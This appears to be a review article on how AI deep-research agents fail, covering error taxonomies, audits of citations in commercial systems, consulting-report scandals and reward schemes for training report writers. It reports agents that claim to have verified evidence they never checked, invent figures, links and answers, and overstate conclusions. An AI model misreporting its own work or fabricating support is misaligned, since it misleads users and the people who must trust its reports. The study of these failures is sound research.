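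They counted mechanical faults, such as malformed commands, dead links and blocked pages, separately. These faults predict failure poorly. On GAIA, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained one, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps contained one, but it answered 17% of the questions correctly. An agent that types a web address into the search box wastes a step and can usually recover on the next. Errors of judgement do more harm, and they differ between the two kinds of task.

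### Five ways to miss a short answer

Suppose an agent is looking for the airport that opened in the 1950s, whose first manager became mayor and whose terminal once stood in for a hospital in a film. Yu and colleagues distinguish five errors it could make:

- **Neglected evidence:** the agent opens a page that names the manager, but doesn't use the name.
- **Skimming:** it reads only search snippets and never opens the newspaper article that mentions the film.
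- **Premature stopping:** it finds an airport that fits two clues and answers without checking the third.
- **Unproductive detour:** it spends a dozen steps on the film director's career.
- **Ineffective queries:** it keeps searching for "airports used in films" with small changes of wording.

In one run, an agent that had to identify a band and a video tried searches such as bands with "Saint" in their name. It never retrieved concrete evidence from a page, and it eventually reported that it had failed.

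The table shows how many of 100 runs had each error on BrowseComp and on XBench-DS, a Chinese test of multi-step searching.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | No error | Neglected evidence | Skimming | Stopped early | Detour | Poor queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, MiroThinker | 17% | 17 | 12 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 47 |
| BrowseComp, GPT-5-mini | 15% | 14 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 41 |
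| XBench-DS, MiroThinker | 73% | 72 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini | 41% | 19 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 1 | 3 |

GPT-5-mini often gave up too soon, while MiroThinker kept going but searched badly or overlooked what it had found. The best agents now answer more than 90% of BrowseComp questions, so these proportions come from agents much weaker at searching than today's best. The counts are also slightly flawed, since MiroThinker's BrowseComp counts add up to 106 for 100 tasks.

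In seven of the eight pairings of model and benchmark, the share of error-free runs was within five percentage points of accuracy. Yu and colleagues take this as support for their categories, but the agreement is partly a result of their method. GPT-5 saw the correct answer along with each trace and was told to define success as retrieving everything needed to match that answer, so a run that ended in the wrong answer was unlikely to count as error-free.

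GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS is the exception, with 19% of runs free of error and 41% of answers correct. So at least 22 of its 41 correct answers came from runs with an error, most likely because it stopped early with a good guess.

### Right answers from faulty runs

A larger study suggests that this happens often. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 short-answer traces from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each trace into spans, stretches of work with a single local goal. Language models proposed which spans contained harmful errors, and seven experts checked the proposals, each spending more than 300 hours on the project.

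Errors appeared in 97.3% of the failed runs, but also in 36.9% of the successful ones. Since 67.7% of all runs contained an error, about half of the runs must have failed, and roughly 500 correct answers came from runs with an error.

One of those answers was the title of an essay on the Crimean War. The question said the essay's author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in two years. A helper agent reported finding a historian with seven such talks, but the trace contains no searches by the helper, and some of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent adopted the claim and wrote that it had verified every condition independently. The title was right, so the answer scored full marks. In a report, the claim about the seven talks would have been part of the text delivered to the reader.

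Only 2.9% of the spans devoted to retrieval contained an error, compared with 60.5% of those in which the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues counted a failed search as an error only if the agent went on to rely on it. This keeps the retrieval figure low and helps explain why it seems to conflict with the many poor queries in the BrowseComp results above. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, a 2026 paper that catalogues 555 errors from failed runs, gives some independent support for the importance of decisions. It reports many premature conclusions and overconfident claims in runs where the agent already had the information it needed.

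A bad decision can also affect the searches that follow it. In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from the players' scoring and careers. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking most of the conditions, then spent several steps researching the referee. It used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. It never reconsidered the match, and its answer was wrong.

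### Three ways to spoil a report

For reports, Yu and colleagues use three other categories. In **unsupported synthesis**, the agent fills a gap in the evidence with material its sources don't support. For example, it might find no job figures for an airport with 500,000 passengers and write a plausible number anyway. The researchers say this often happens when the agent tries to complete a demanding structure, such as a table with an empty cell.

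**Ignored contradiction and source bias** are a single category. The agent finds sources that disagree, but relies on an early or prominent one and doesn't mention the others. If one study attributes 900 jobs to an airport and another attributes 300, the report might give only the 900 figure.

**Drift** is a gradual departure from the request. As the agent gathers material, the original instructions become a smaller part of the model's context. A report meant to cover small airports might end up mostly about large hubs, because the web has more material on them, or it might omit a comparison the user asked for.

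The two agents had very different weaknesses. A run could have more than one error, so the counts below overlap.

| Runs out of 100 | Open Deep Research | Step-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Ignored contradiction or source bias | 10 | 23 |
| Unsupported synthesis | 25 | 80 |
| Drift | 51 | 7 |

Their benchmark scores were much closer. On RACE, which compares each report with a reference report, Open Deep Research scored 0.536 and Step-DeepResearch 0.480. The agent with fewer faulty runs therefore scored higher, and because the RACE formula compresses differences, its underlying marks were about 25% above Step-DeepResearch's. But Step-DeepResearch still received about 92% of the reference reports' marks, even though four out of five of its reports contained unsupported material. On the short-answer tasks, a model with so few error-free runs usually had correspondingly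 low accuracy.

The citation test, FACT, which skips uncited claims, separated the agents no better, at 0.468 and 0.414.

In Step-DeepResearch, unsupported synthesis was about as common in runs that ignored a contradiction (18 of 23) as in all the agent's runs (80%). These counts don't support Yu and colleagues' warning that the two failures form a dangerous combination in this agent, where one sets off another. The link is much clearer in Open Deep Research. Nine of its ten runs with an ignored contradiction also had unsupported synthesis, compared with the two or three expected by chance, but ten runs are too few to say why.

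The comparison between short answers and reports has bigger weaknesses. No agent did both kinds of task, and the four systems ran on four different models. Some of the contrast also comes from the labels, because each kind of task had its own failure categories. GPT-5 could not label a report run as a premature stop, even if the agent had invented a figure because it quit searching too early.

GPT-5 also powered Open Deep Research, so it was judging its own output in half of the report runs. It may have accepted claims that matched what it had learned in training. But it found drift in 51 of those runs, so it was not always lenient.

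The results also do not test Step-DeepResearch as the Chinese company StepFun built it. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), StepFun argues that "search is not research" and that optimising for short-answer questions produces something more like an efficient web crawler than a researcher. StepFun trained a 32-billion-parameter model to plan, cross-check and write, but Yu and colleagues ran the framework with a different model, Step-3.5-Flash.

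### Fourteen failure modes in about 1,000 reports

In a broader study of reports, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) had seven experts rewrite the 100 requests in DeepResearch Bench to include detailed requirements on length, scope and format. The resulting benchmark, FINDER, has 419 checklist items. The team then used about 1,000 reports from various agents to build DEFT, a classification of failures.

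To avoid fixing the categories in advance, the team used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label raw material first and group the labels afterwards. The team used five language models from different companies to describe what had gone wrong in each run, merged similar descriptions until 51 remained, and then grouped these into 14 failure modes. Over three rounds, three experts labelled samples of up to 54 runs and refined the definitions. The team then tried the categories on 36 runs from two other agents and found no failure that needed a new category.

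The models started with three example categories, so the method was less open than it sounds. One of those categories, failure to understand requirements, appears almost word for word in the final list.

| Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Invented content that looks like research | 18.95% |
| Too little outside information | 16.30% |
| Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Wrong style, format or components | 10.73% |
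| Misunderstood request | 10.55% |
| No verification of sources or data | 8.72% |
| Plan not adapted to circumstances | 5.60% |
| Careless or overconfident analysis | 4.31% |
| Six other modes | 13.75% |

These percentages are shares of all failures, not of reports, so they can't be compared with the 80 runs in 100 above, but the pattern is similar. Invented content, thin research and missing verification all leave claims without support, and together make up 44% of the failures. Misunderstood requests and missing components, which overlap with drift, make up another 21%. The failure mode that covers contradictions between sources accounts for only 2.91%. Contradictions may be rare, or they may be easy to miss because an evaluator has to compare two sources to find one.

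The OPPO team also scored each agent on three groups of failures: reasoning, retrieval and generation. With $E_i$ failures in group $i$ over $|D| = 100$ tasks, the score is

$$S_i = |D| \cos\left(\frac{E_i}{|D|} \cdot \frac{\pi}{2}\right).$$

Reversing the formula gives the number of failures in each category. Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, had 23 in reasoning, 38 in retrieval and 87 in generation, while Google's agent had 29, 15 and 29. Kimi K2 understood the requests slightly better than Google's agent but failed three times as often at writing.

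In an essay on three famous investors, Kimi K2 wrote that the family fund of Duan Yongping, a Chinese investor, had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Such figures are generally not public, so the team judged that the number was probably invented. That judgment is based on implausibility, so some claims classed as invented may have a source that nobody found.

The requests probably encouraged invention. One called for simulations and interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that only reads the web can't do. Another, on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, required a statistical analysis of publication databases. Perplexity's agent planned 11 chapters, found it couldn't access the databases, and wrote the chapters anyway. A good researcher would have told the client the analysis was impossible. With more modest requests, the share of invented content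 might well be lower.

Some short-answer errors, such as neglected evidence, also occur in reports. Google's agent, for example, had to estimate the market for the carbon strips through which metro trains draw current. It found and cited a paper on strip wear in the Guangzhou metro, but calculated the market from a replacement rate for high-speed trains. The report still had a complete market estimate and a relevant paper in its references.

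### Why a dissenting study disappears

An agent may ignore a contradiction because it stops at the first document that seems to settle the question. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this by adding one plausible document that directly states a conflicting answer, while keeping the task, the accurate records and the search tool the same. The agents did not consistently work out the answer from the records, even when they had found them. Since only the added document changed, this is good evidence that an easy answer can make agents stop researching too early.

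Agents in one study were also more likely to use a point when more of the retrieved passages repeated it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how six agents used the passages they retrieved. The study grouped passages on the same point and looked at the groups most relevant to the request. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. They also made less use of material that arrived late in a run, even when its quality had improved.

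On the airport question, several consultants' studies that use the same method would form a large group, and the one regional study that found no benefit would form a small one. If that study also turned up late, the agent would have two reasons to pass over it.

A stronger model may not reduce an agent's preferences for early and repeated material. When Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in one agent, these preferences barely changed. They tested only 20 tasks, though, and both models are now old.

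An agent can leave out some disagreements between sources without being at fault. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts a conflict as missed only if the sources differ substantially on a central fact and the agent blends them into one conclusion without qualification. A difference in how much detail two sources give doesn't count as a conflict.

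Source bias can make a report wrong even when every citation supports its claim. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compares agents' articles with high-quality Wikipedia articles. One agent running on GPT-4.1 had a conflict rate of 2.94% with its own cited sources but 24.69% with Wikipedia, most likely because it accurately repeated unreliable pages.

### The same agents on both kinds of task

Zhan and colleagues gave the same six agents 50 open-ended and 50 short-answer tasks, which avoids one weakness of the earlier comparison. Five of the agents were commercial products, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The researchers split each run into individual claims and checked them against the pages the agent had retrieved. Overall, between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in any of those pages. Another 7% to 21% cited a page that didn't support them, although another retrieved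 page might have.

Unsupported claims were more common on the short-answer tasks, and wrong citations were more common on the open-ended ones. This comparison doesn't separate the type of task from its difficulty, because the researchers picked tasks that had caused many errors in two other agents, and half of the short-answer questions had no correct answer. The first result seems to contradict the idea that agents make up more when they write reports, but it may reflect how hard the short-answer tasks were.

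The researchers' explanation is still useful. A short question calls for one exact fact, so an agent that can't find it fails visibly. An agent writing a report can draw on broader material and hide what it couldn't find.

Agents also invent short answers to questions that have none. Google's agent answered all 25 of the unanswerable questions in both of its attempts, while OpenAI's agent correctly declined seven. A benchmark can easily catch these inventions if it includes such questions.

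Errors can also spread within a run. In the traces from Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. However, fewer than 2% of any agent's planned actions relied on something it had made up earlier, so most errors don't change the direction of the research but stay in the notes until the agent writes the report.

### From a search snippet to a finished sentence

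One of the traces Yu and colleagues describe is from the request about an airport with 500,000 passengers. The run had unsupported synthesis and an ignored contradiction but no drift. That combination occurred in 17 of Step-DeepResearch's runs and none of Open Deep Research's, so the report must be Step-DeepResearch's.

The agent searched for economic impact studies and got a snippet about Rapid City Regional Airport in South Dakota. The snippet put direct spending at $295 million in 2023. The agent never managed to open the full study, but its report gave direct spending as $153 million and total impact as $188 million, for 338,000 passengers. The $153 million may come from another year or use another definition, but the report didn't mention the $295 million or explain the difference.

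The agent did the same with other airports. It failed to open the study of Palm Springs airport, but credited the airport with 18,377 jobs. Some of its citations were placeholders from its own notes instead of references to real pages.

It then estimated the jobs at an airport of the requested size. The report quoted two ratios, 0.0114 jobs per departing seat for the smallest airports and 0.005 for somewhat larger ones. For 500,000 seats, these give

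$$500{,}000 \times 0.0114 = 5{,}700 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 500{,}000 \times 0.005 = 2{,}500.$$

The report gave 1,560, which matches neither. A reader could have caught this mistake with a calculator, without opening any sources, but only by stopping to check that sentence.

Now suppose the user had asked only for Rapid City's direct spending in 2023, and the answer key listed $295 million. An agent that replied "$153 million" would have scored zero, whatever caused the mistake, because its answer would have contained nothing else to earn credit.

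In the report, the same number was one of dozens, none of which had a stored answer. It had the right units and a plausible size, and the paragraph around it answered the question. A judge that didn't open the sources could even have rewarded it, because a report with a figure for each airport looks more complete than one with a note that the studies couldn't be opened.

A reader who agreed with the main conclusion would have no reason to doubt the number either, because the effect on the region would probably have been measurable with either 1,560 jobs or 5,700. The mistake would matter to a council that copied the 1,560 figure into a funding application.

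## Errors found in the reports of deployed systems

Yu and colleagues could trace the Rapid City figure from snippet to report because they had the agent's trace. Auditors of commercial products usually have only the finished report and its links. They split the text into claims, open each cited page, and check whether the page exists, whether it covers the same subject and whether it supports the claim. For example, a report might say that an airport supports 900 jobs and link to the airport's website. The link might work and the page might discuss the airport's economic impact, but give no figure for jobs.

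### An early audit of nine systems

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public systems, including the research modes of five products, on 303 questions. Of these questions, 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

The researchers built two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A tick in the citation grid means that the answer cites that source for that statement, while a tick in the support grid means that the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. A citation is bad if it has no matching tick in the support grid. If a statement's whole row in the support grid is empty, none of the listed sources supports it.

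A language model filled in the support grid, which took about 80,000 checks. Two annotators did 100 checks by hand, and their verdicts correlated with the model's at 0.62, which is only moderate agreement. The researchers left out about 15% of the pages because the software couldn't get past paywalls or dead links to read them.

| Research mode (August 2025) | Unsupported statements | Citation precision | One-sided answers to debate questions |
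|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear. The share of unsupported statements covers only statements that help to answer the question, and by the model's count only 12% of Gemini's did. At about 24 statements per answer, Gemini's unsupported share of 53.6% is based on roughly three statements per answer. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation precision as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table. For GPT-5, three other measures are exactly 87.5% and the unsupported share is exactly 12.5%, which would be an odd coincidence for averages over hundreds of answers.

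Other audits rank the same companies differently. Perplexity had the best citation precision of four agents in the 2025 test by Du and colleagues, at 90%, but came fourth of five in DeepTRACE. On investment reports, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that sources supported the claims of OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents most often. Gemini's reports were strong in other respects but did worse on this measure. The audits used different questions, dates and judges, so each rate describes a product's answers to one set of questions at one time and could be much higher or lower for other questions.

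### Invented sources

A program can test whether a page exists without understanding the report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links in reports that Du and colleagues had collected in 2025. Dead links were looked up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They were classed as invented if the archive had no saved copy to show that the page had once existed.

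By this test, Google's research agent invented 13.3% of its 11,309 links and OpenAI's invented 3.5% of its 4,121. An average Google report had 113 links, so about 15 of them were invented. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but the true rates could also be lower, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented.

Developers can largely fix the problem of dead links. When researchers gave three chatbots a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each chatbot.

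Whether a tool invents references may also depend on how many the user asks for. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which tested searches for cardiology papers, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh place.

The checking method can also produce errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of survey papers on language models were fake. Reading the reference lists directly from the papers' source files later reduced the measured rate to about 0.14%. Most of the apparent fakes had come from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

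### Real sources that don't support the claim

In the audits that measure it, faulty support for claims is much more common than invented sources. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own research agent for *Cited but Not Verified*. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. But a judge found that the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims they were cited for. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

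These rates may be too harsh. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage, so an agent would lose marks for those sentences even if the citation was meant only for the last one. The sample may also be smaller than reported. Onweller and colleagues say they used 130 questions, but several of their success rates, such as 16.7% and 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions per model, while all of them are possible with 30.

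*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar gap in answers to biomedical research questions from three open models. Nearly all the papers the models cited existed, but of 4,649 real citations, only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any support that appeared only in the body of a paper.

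*DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system for screening venture capital deals. Two human reviewers independently rated all 240 cited claims in 20 of the system's reports. They found full support for 84.2% of the claims and at least partial support for 93.3%. These rates are higher than in most automatic audits, but the system's own developers ran the study and deal screening is a narrow task. Fourteen of the 20 reports still needed correction. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down overstated or partly supported claims, eight removed or replaced unsupported claims, and only three repaired a citation.

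### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A paragraph's conclusion can overstate the evidence even when every citation is accurate. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. Their software picks out a report's main conclusions, then searches all the documents the report cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 or more meaning that it materially overstates the evidence.

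One report concluded that an approach to generating images looked more promising than its main rival. It cited a paper in which a model using that approach beat a rival model in human ratings, but the report's conclusion did not reflect a table in the same paper that showed the first model losing on another test.

On four sets of research questions, Gemini Deep Research overstated 85% to 93% of its conclusions. The rate was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini was a complete research product, but the other two were models with a web search tool, so the figures do not compare the three companies' research modes. Two annotators scored 73 of the conclusions without knowing which system wrote them. One annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's "materially overstated" ratings, so the judge may be too strict.

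Some systems did not open most of the pages they cited. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically extracts of under 600 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The rate of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone reduced the rate much less.

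### Claims with no source and answers with one side

When a claim has no citation, an auditor doesn't know which page to check. DeepTRACE therefore compares each statement with every source listed in the answer. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, instead labels a claim "LLM memory" when it has no relevant passage to draw on, so readers know which sentences to check first. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found such labels in a first batch of reports and almost none in a second.

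Selective sourcing is the hardest fault for these audits to measure. DeepTRACE counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it contains no statement supporting one of the two positions, so a single contrary sentence is enough to pass. Even so, more than half of the answers from each research mode failed. But some questions invited a one-sided reply, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent that listed only reasons was answering the question as worded, even if that did not serve the user's interests.

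The test also covers only a report's statements, not its choice of sources. An airport report that left out the unfavourable studies could pass DeepTRACE by including one sentence of doubt. The search by Singha Roy and colleagues would not find the missing studies either, because it covers only documents that the report cites. Finding omissions takes someone who knows the subject. The reviewers in *DealsFlow* found nine material issues that the 20 reports did not mention.

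### The KPMG and Deloitte reports

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, later examined the report's 45 citations. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five accurately identified a real source, 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had altered titles or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

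GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with the case studies that cited them. By its count, 12 supported the case study, seven partly did and 14 did not. For example, the report described AI agents at a Japanese railway company, but the best match for its citation was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. In a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the word "agents" referred to people.

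GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors. However, The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings, and that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG's report said about them. KPMG took the report down in June 2026, about eight months after publication. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the firm said that it was investigating and that it expects staff to check AI content against independent sources.

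GPTZero suspects that the errors arose because someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents and copied the results without checking them. It bases this on the pattern of mistakes, such as consistently paraphrased titles, and doesn't name a tool. No source shows that KPMG used a deep research agent.

The government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a plan to deal with shortages of health workers, and released the 526-page report in May 2025. That November, the local news outlet The Independent revealed in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that the report cited research papers that don't exist. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the false citations named real researchers who had not worked on the papers.

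Deloitte acknowledged that four citations were incorrect but stood by its findings, according to The Independent. The citations supported claims on subjects including recruitment and virtual care. The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* says the firm later admitted using AI for a small number of citations and faced a complaint to the province's accounting regulator. The coverage doesn't identify the AI tool. Deloitte's findings may well hold without those four citations, but the client would have to check what other evidence supports each affected claim.

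In both cases, months after publication, outsiders found errors that the firm's own review had missed. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* describes problems in four more reports, from PwC Middle East, and The Next Web mentions a withdrawn report from EY. GPTZero uses an automated search to look for faulty reports, and journalists write about the bad ones, so these cases don't show what share of consulting reports contain such errors, or whether reports written with AI contain more of them than other reports.

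### How often readers open the sources

The best large-scale evidence on whether people check sources comes from search summaries, not research reports. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results. The study counted only the next page a person visited and the first three sources, so it missed some clicks. A person looking up a quick fact also has less reason to check sources than a client who has commissioned a report.

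People rarely checked references even when they had to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students from one university can't represent all users, but the result fits the browsing data.

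Regular users of a research tool may check the evidence more often as they get to know it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from Asta. The rate at which users clicked on the evidence behind a claim rose by 27% in relative terms between their first query and their fourth.

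## Training agents to write reports without an answer key

When developers train an agent on short-answer tasks, they usually have it attempt each question several times. A judge compares each answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then converts each attempt's reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

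where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. Training makes the agent's choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and its choices in the others less likely.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to name the airport that once stood in for a hospital, and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts were right or all were wrong, the rewards would be identical and the agent would learn nothing from the question.

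### Search skill at low cost

In *Marco DeepResearch*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it to imitate example traces, then used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 questions. The full training set included more than 12,000 generated questions and several public collections.

They took particular care to avoid questions with a second valid answer. For part of their data, one model writes the clues and another searches for a different answer that fits them all. If it finds one, a third model adds a clue and the search starts again, for up to ten rounds.

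Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 68.3% to 75.0% on one set of XBench-DS questions, but only from 16.5% to 17.3% on a sample of BrowseComp. Without further training, the agent scored 32.3% on that sample when it could restart with an empty history, propose several answers and check each one. It scored 47.1% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, about the same as Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent with 30 billion parameters.

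This is a good result for such a small model, but the checking relies on clues that a report request doesn't contain. The Marco team tested the agent only on search benchmarks, so their results don't show whether it can write a report.

### A reward that separates good reports from better ones

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained its first deep research model both on tasks with correct answers and on open-ended tasks with rubrics. OpenAI graded both kinds using a model that reasons before marking. The card's account of the training doesn't give the proportion of each kind, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

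With GRPO, a reward for reports has to rank several reports on the same request correctly, with enough distance between their scores to learn from, but it doesn't have to measure quality on an absolute scale. *QUEST*, a paper from Ohio State University and Amazon, describes two simpler schemes that failed at this. When a judge marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met, about half of the reports scored close to 1. When the judge instead compared each report with one by a stronger model and declared a win, tie or loss, nearly every report lost.

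Their final scheme scores each report relative to a reference report, as RACE does, and a program then converts that score into one of five reward levels. A report that equals the reference gets the maximum reward of 1, so a much better report gets no more. For weaker reports, the reward falls in steps of 0.25, reaching zero for relative scores below 0.425. A report that scores 0.425 earned about 74% of the reference's marks, so the levels spread out differences that the RACE formula compresses.

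With $s_{\text{rubric}}$ for this level and $s_{\text{fact}}$ for the share of checkable citations that support their claims, the full reward is

$$R = 0.75\, s_{\text{rubric}} + 0.25\, s_{\text{fact}}\, s_{\text{rubric}}.$$

A report at level 0.5 with 80% of its citations supported gets 0.475. Because the second term also contains $s_{\text{rubric}}$, good citations can't make up for failing the request. The agent gets no citation credit for an uncited claim, but it isn't penalized for one either, as long as the report contains some citations.

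The researchers compared the same model at successive stages of training. Fine-tuning improved most of its scores on tasks with checkable answers but made its reports worse. Reinforcement learning then improved the reports substantially but slightly lowered its scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. The finished 35-billion-parameter agent scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 47.0 for OpenAI's first agent.

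Such rewards are slow to compute. QUEST's evaluation programs took about four minutes on average to score one attempt, and up to 30 minutes.

### Criteria that change during training

QUEST's rubric for each request stays the same throughout training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, instead revise the rubric as the agent learns. Their 8-billion-parameter agent first imitated 16,000 traces generated by GPT-5, covering both short answers and reports. Reinforcement learning then used about 9,000 report requests and no short-answer questions. It works as follows:

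1. Before training, a program searches the web for each request, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the results. About 4,000 of the requests already had rubrics, which take the place of these. The initial criteria stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent researches the request several times and writes a report each time.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports and the material behind them, then adds criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying search results word for word.
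4. GPT-4.1-mini marks every report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and a program computes a weighted score as in ResearchRubrics.
5. The program adds small rewards for format, searching and citations, and GRPO updates the agent.
6. The program drops any added criterion on which all the reports got the same mark. Of the rest, it keeps a fixed number whose marks vary most.

Suppose the agent writes four reports on small airports. All four estimate the number of jobs, so each gets a mark of 1 and the program drops that criterion. Only one report mentions a regional study that found no benefit, so the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. All four define "significant", but only one does so fully, so the marks are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the program has room for only one criterion, it keeps the one about the regional study, which has the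 higher standard deviation.

Dropping the criterion on jobs loses nothing at that step, because equal marks cancel out when GRPO subtracts the mean. But the program also drops a criterion that all four reports fail. And if neither the initial search nor any of the agent's attempts finds the regional study, GPT-4.1 has no evidence for a criterion about it. The method can therefore teach the agent to do consistently what it already does sometimes, but is much less able to correct an omission in every attempt.

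The full run took 25 days and raised the average score on four report benchmarks from 53.9 to 63.7. OpenAI's agent averaged 64.9. On ScholarQA-CS2, the computer science benchmark whose judge Hwang and colleagues tested, citation precision rose from 65.3% to 88.6%.

Shao and colleagues also ran shorter experiments to find out which parts of the rubric mattered. Replacing fixed criteria with evolving ones raised the average slightly, from 57.3 to 58.2 after 650 steps. Basing the fixed criteria on a web search seems to matter more. The average started at 55.0. Training with one general rubric for every request lowered it to 53.9, while criteria that a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.2 and criteria based on a search raised it to 56.7.

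Even the last of these gains came almost entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, where the score rose by 9.4 points. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed by +0.4, −2.7 and −0.1. These runs trained only on scientific requests, which suits ScholarQA-CS2, and citations make up half of that benchmark's score. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can learn to cite than that they can learn to write better reports in general.

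### Who should write the criteria

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* used human choices to train a model to write rubrics. Three experts chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. A rubric earned a reward of +1 if a judge using it scored the experts' choice higher and −1 if not, with further adjustments for format and apparent quality.

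On new pairs, the learned rubrics matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by GPT-5 and 48.8% for a general rubric, which is about chance. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. The researchers treat this as a practical upper bound, but a rubric could exceed it because the target is the majority vote of three experts. The share of unanimous votes implies that experts sided with the majority about 86% of the time, although that figure counts each expert's own vote.

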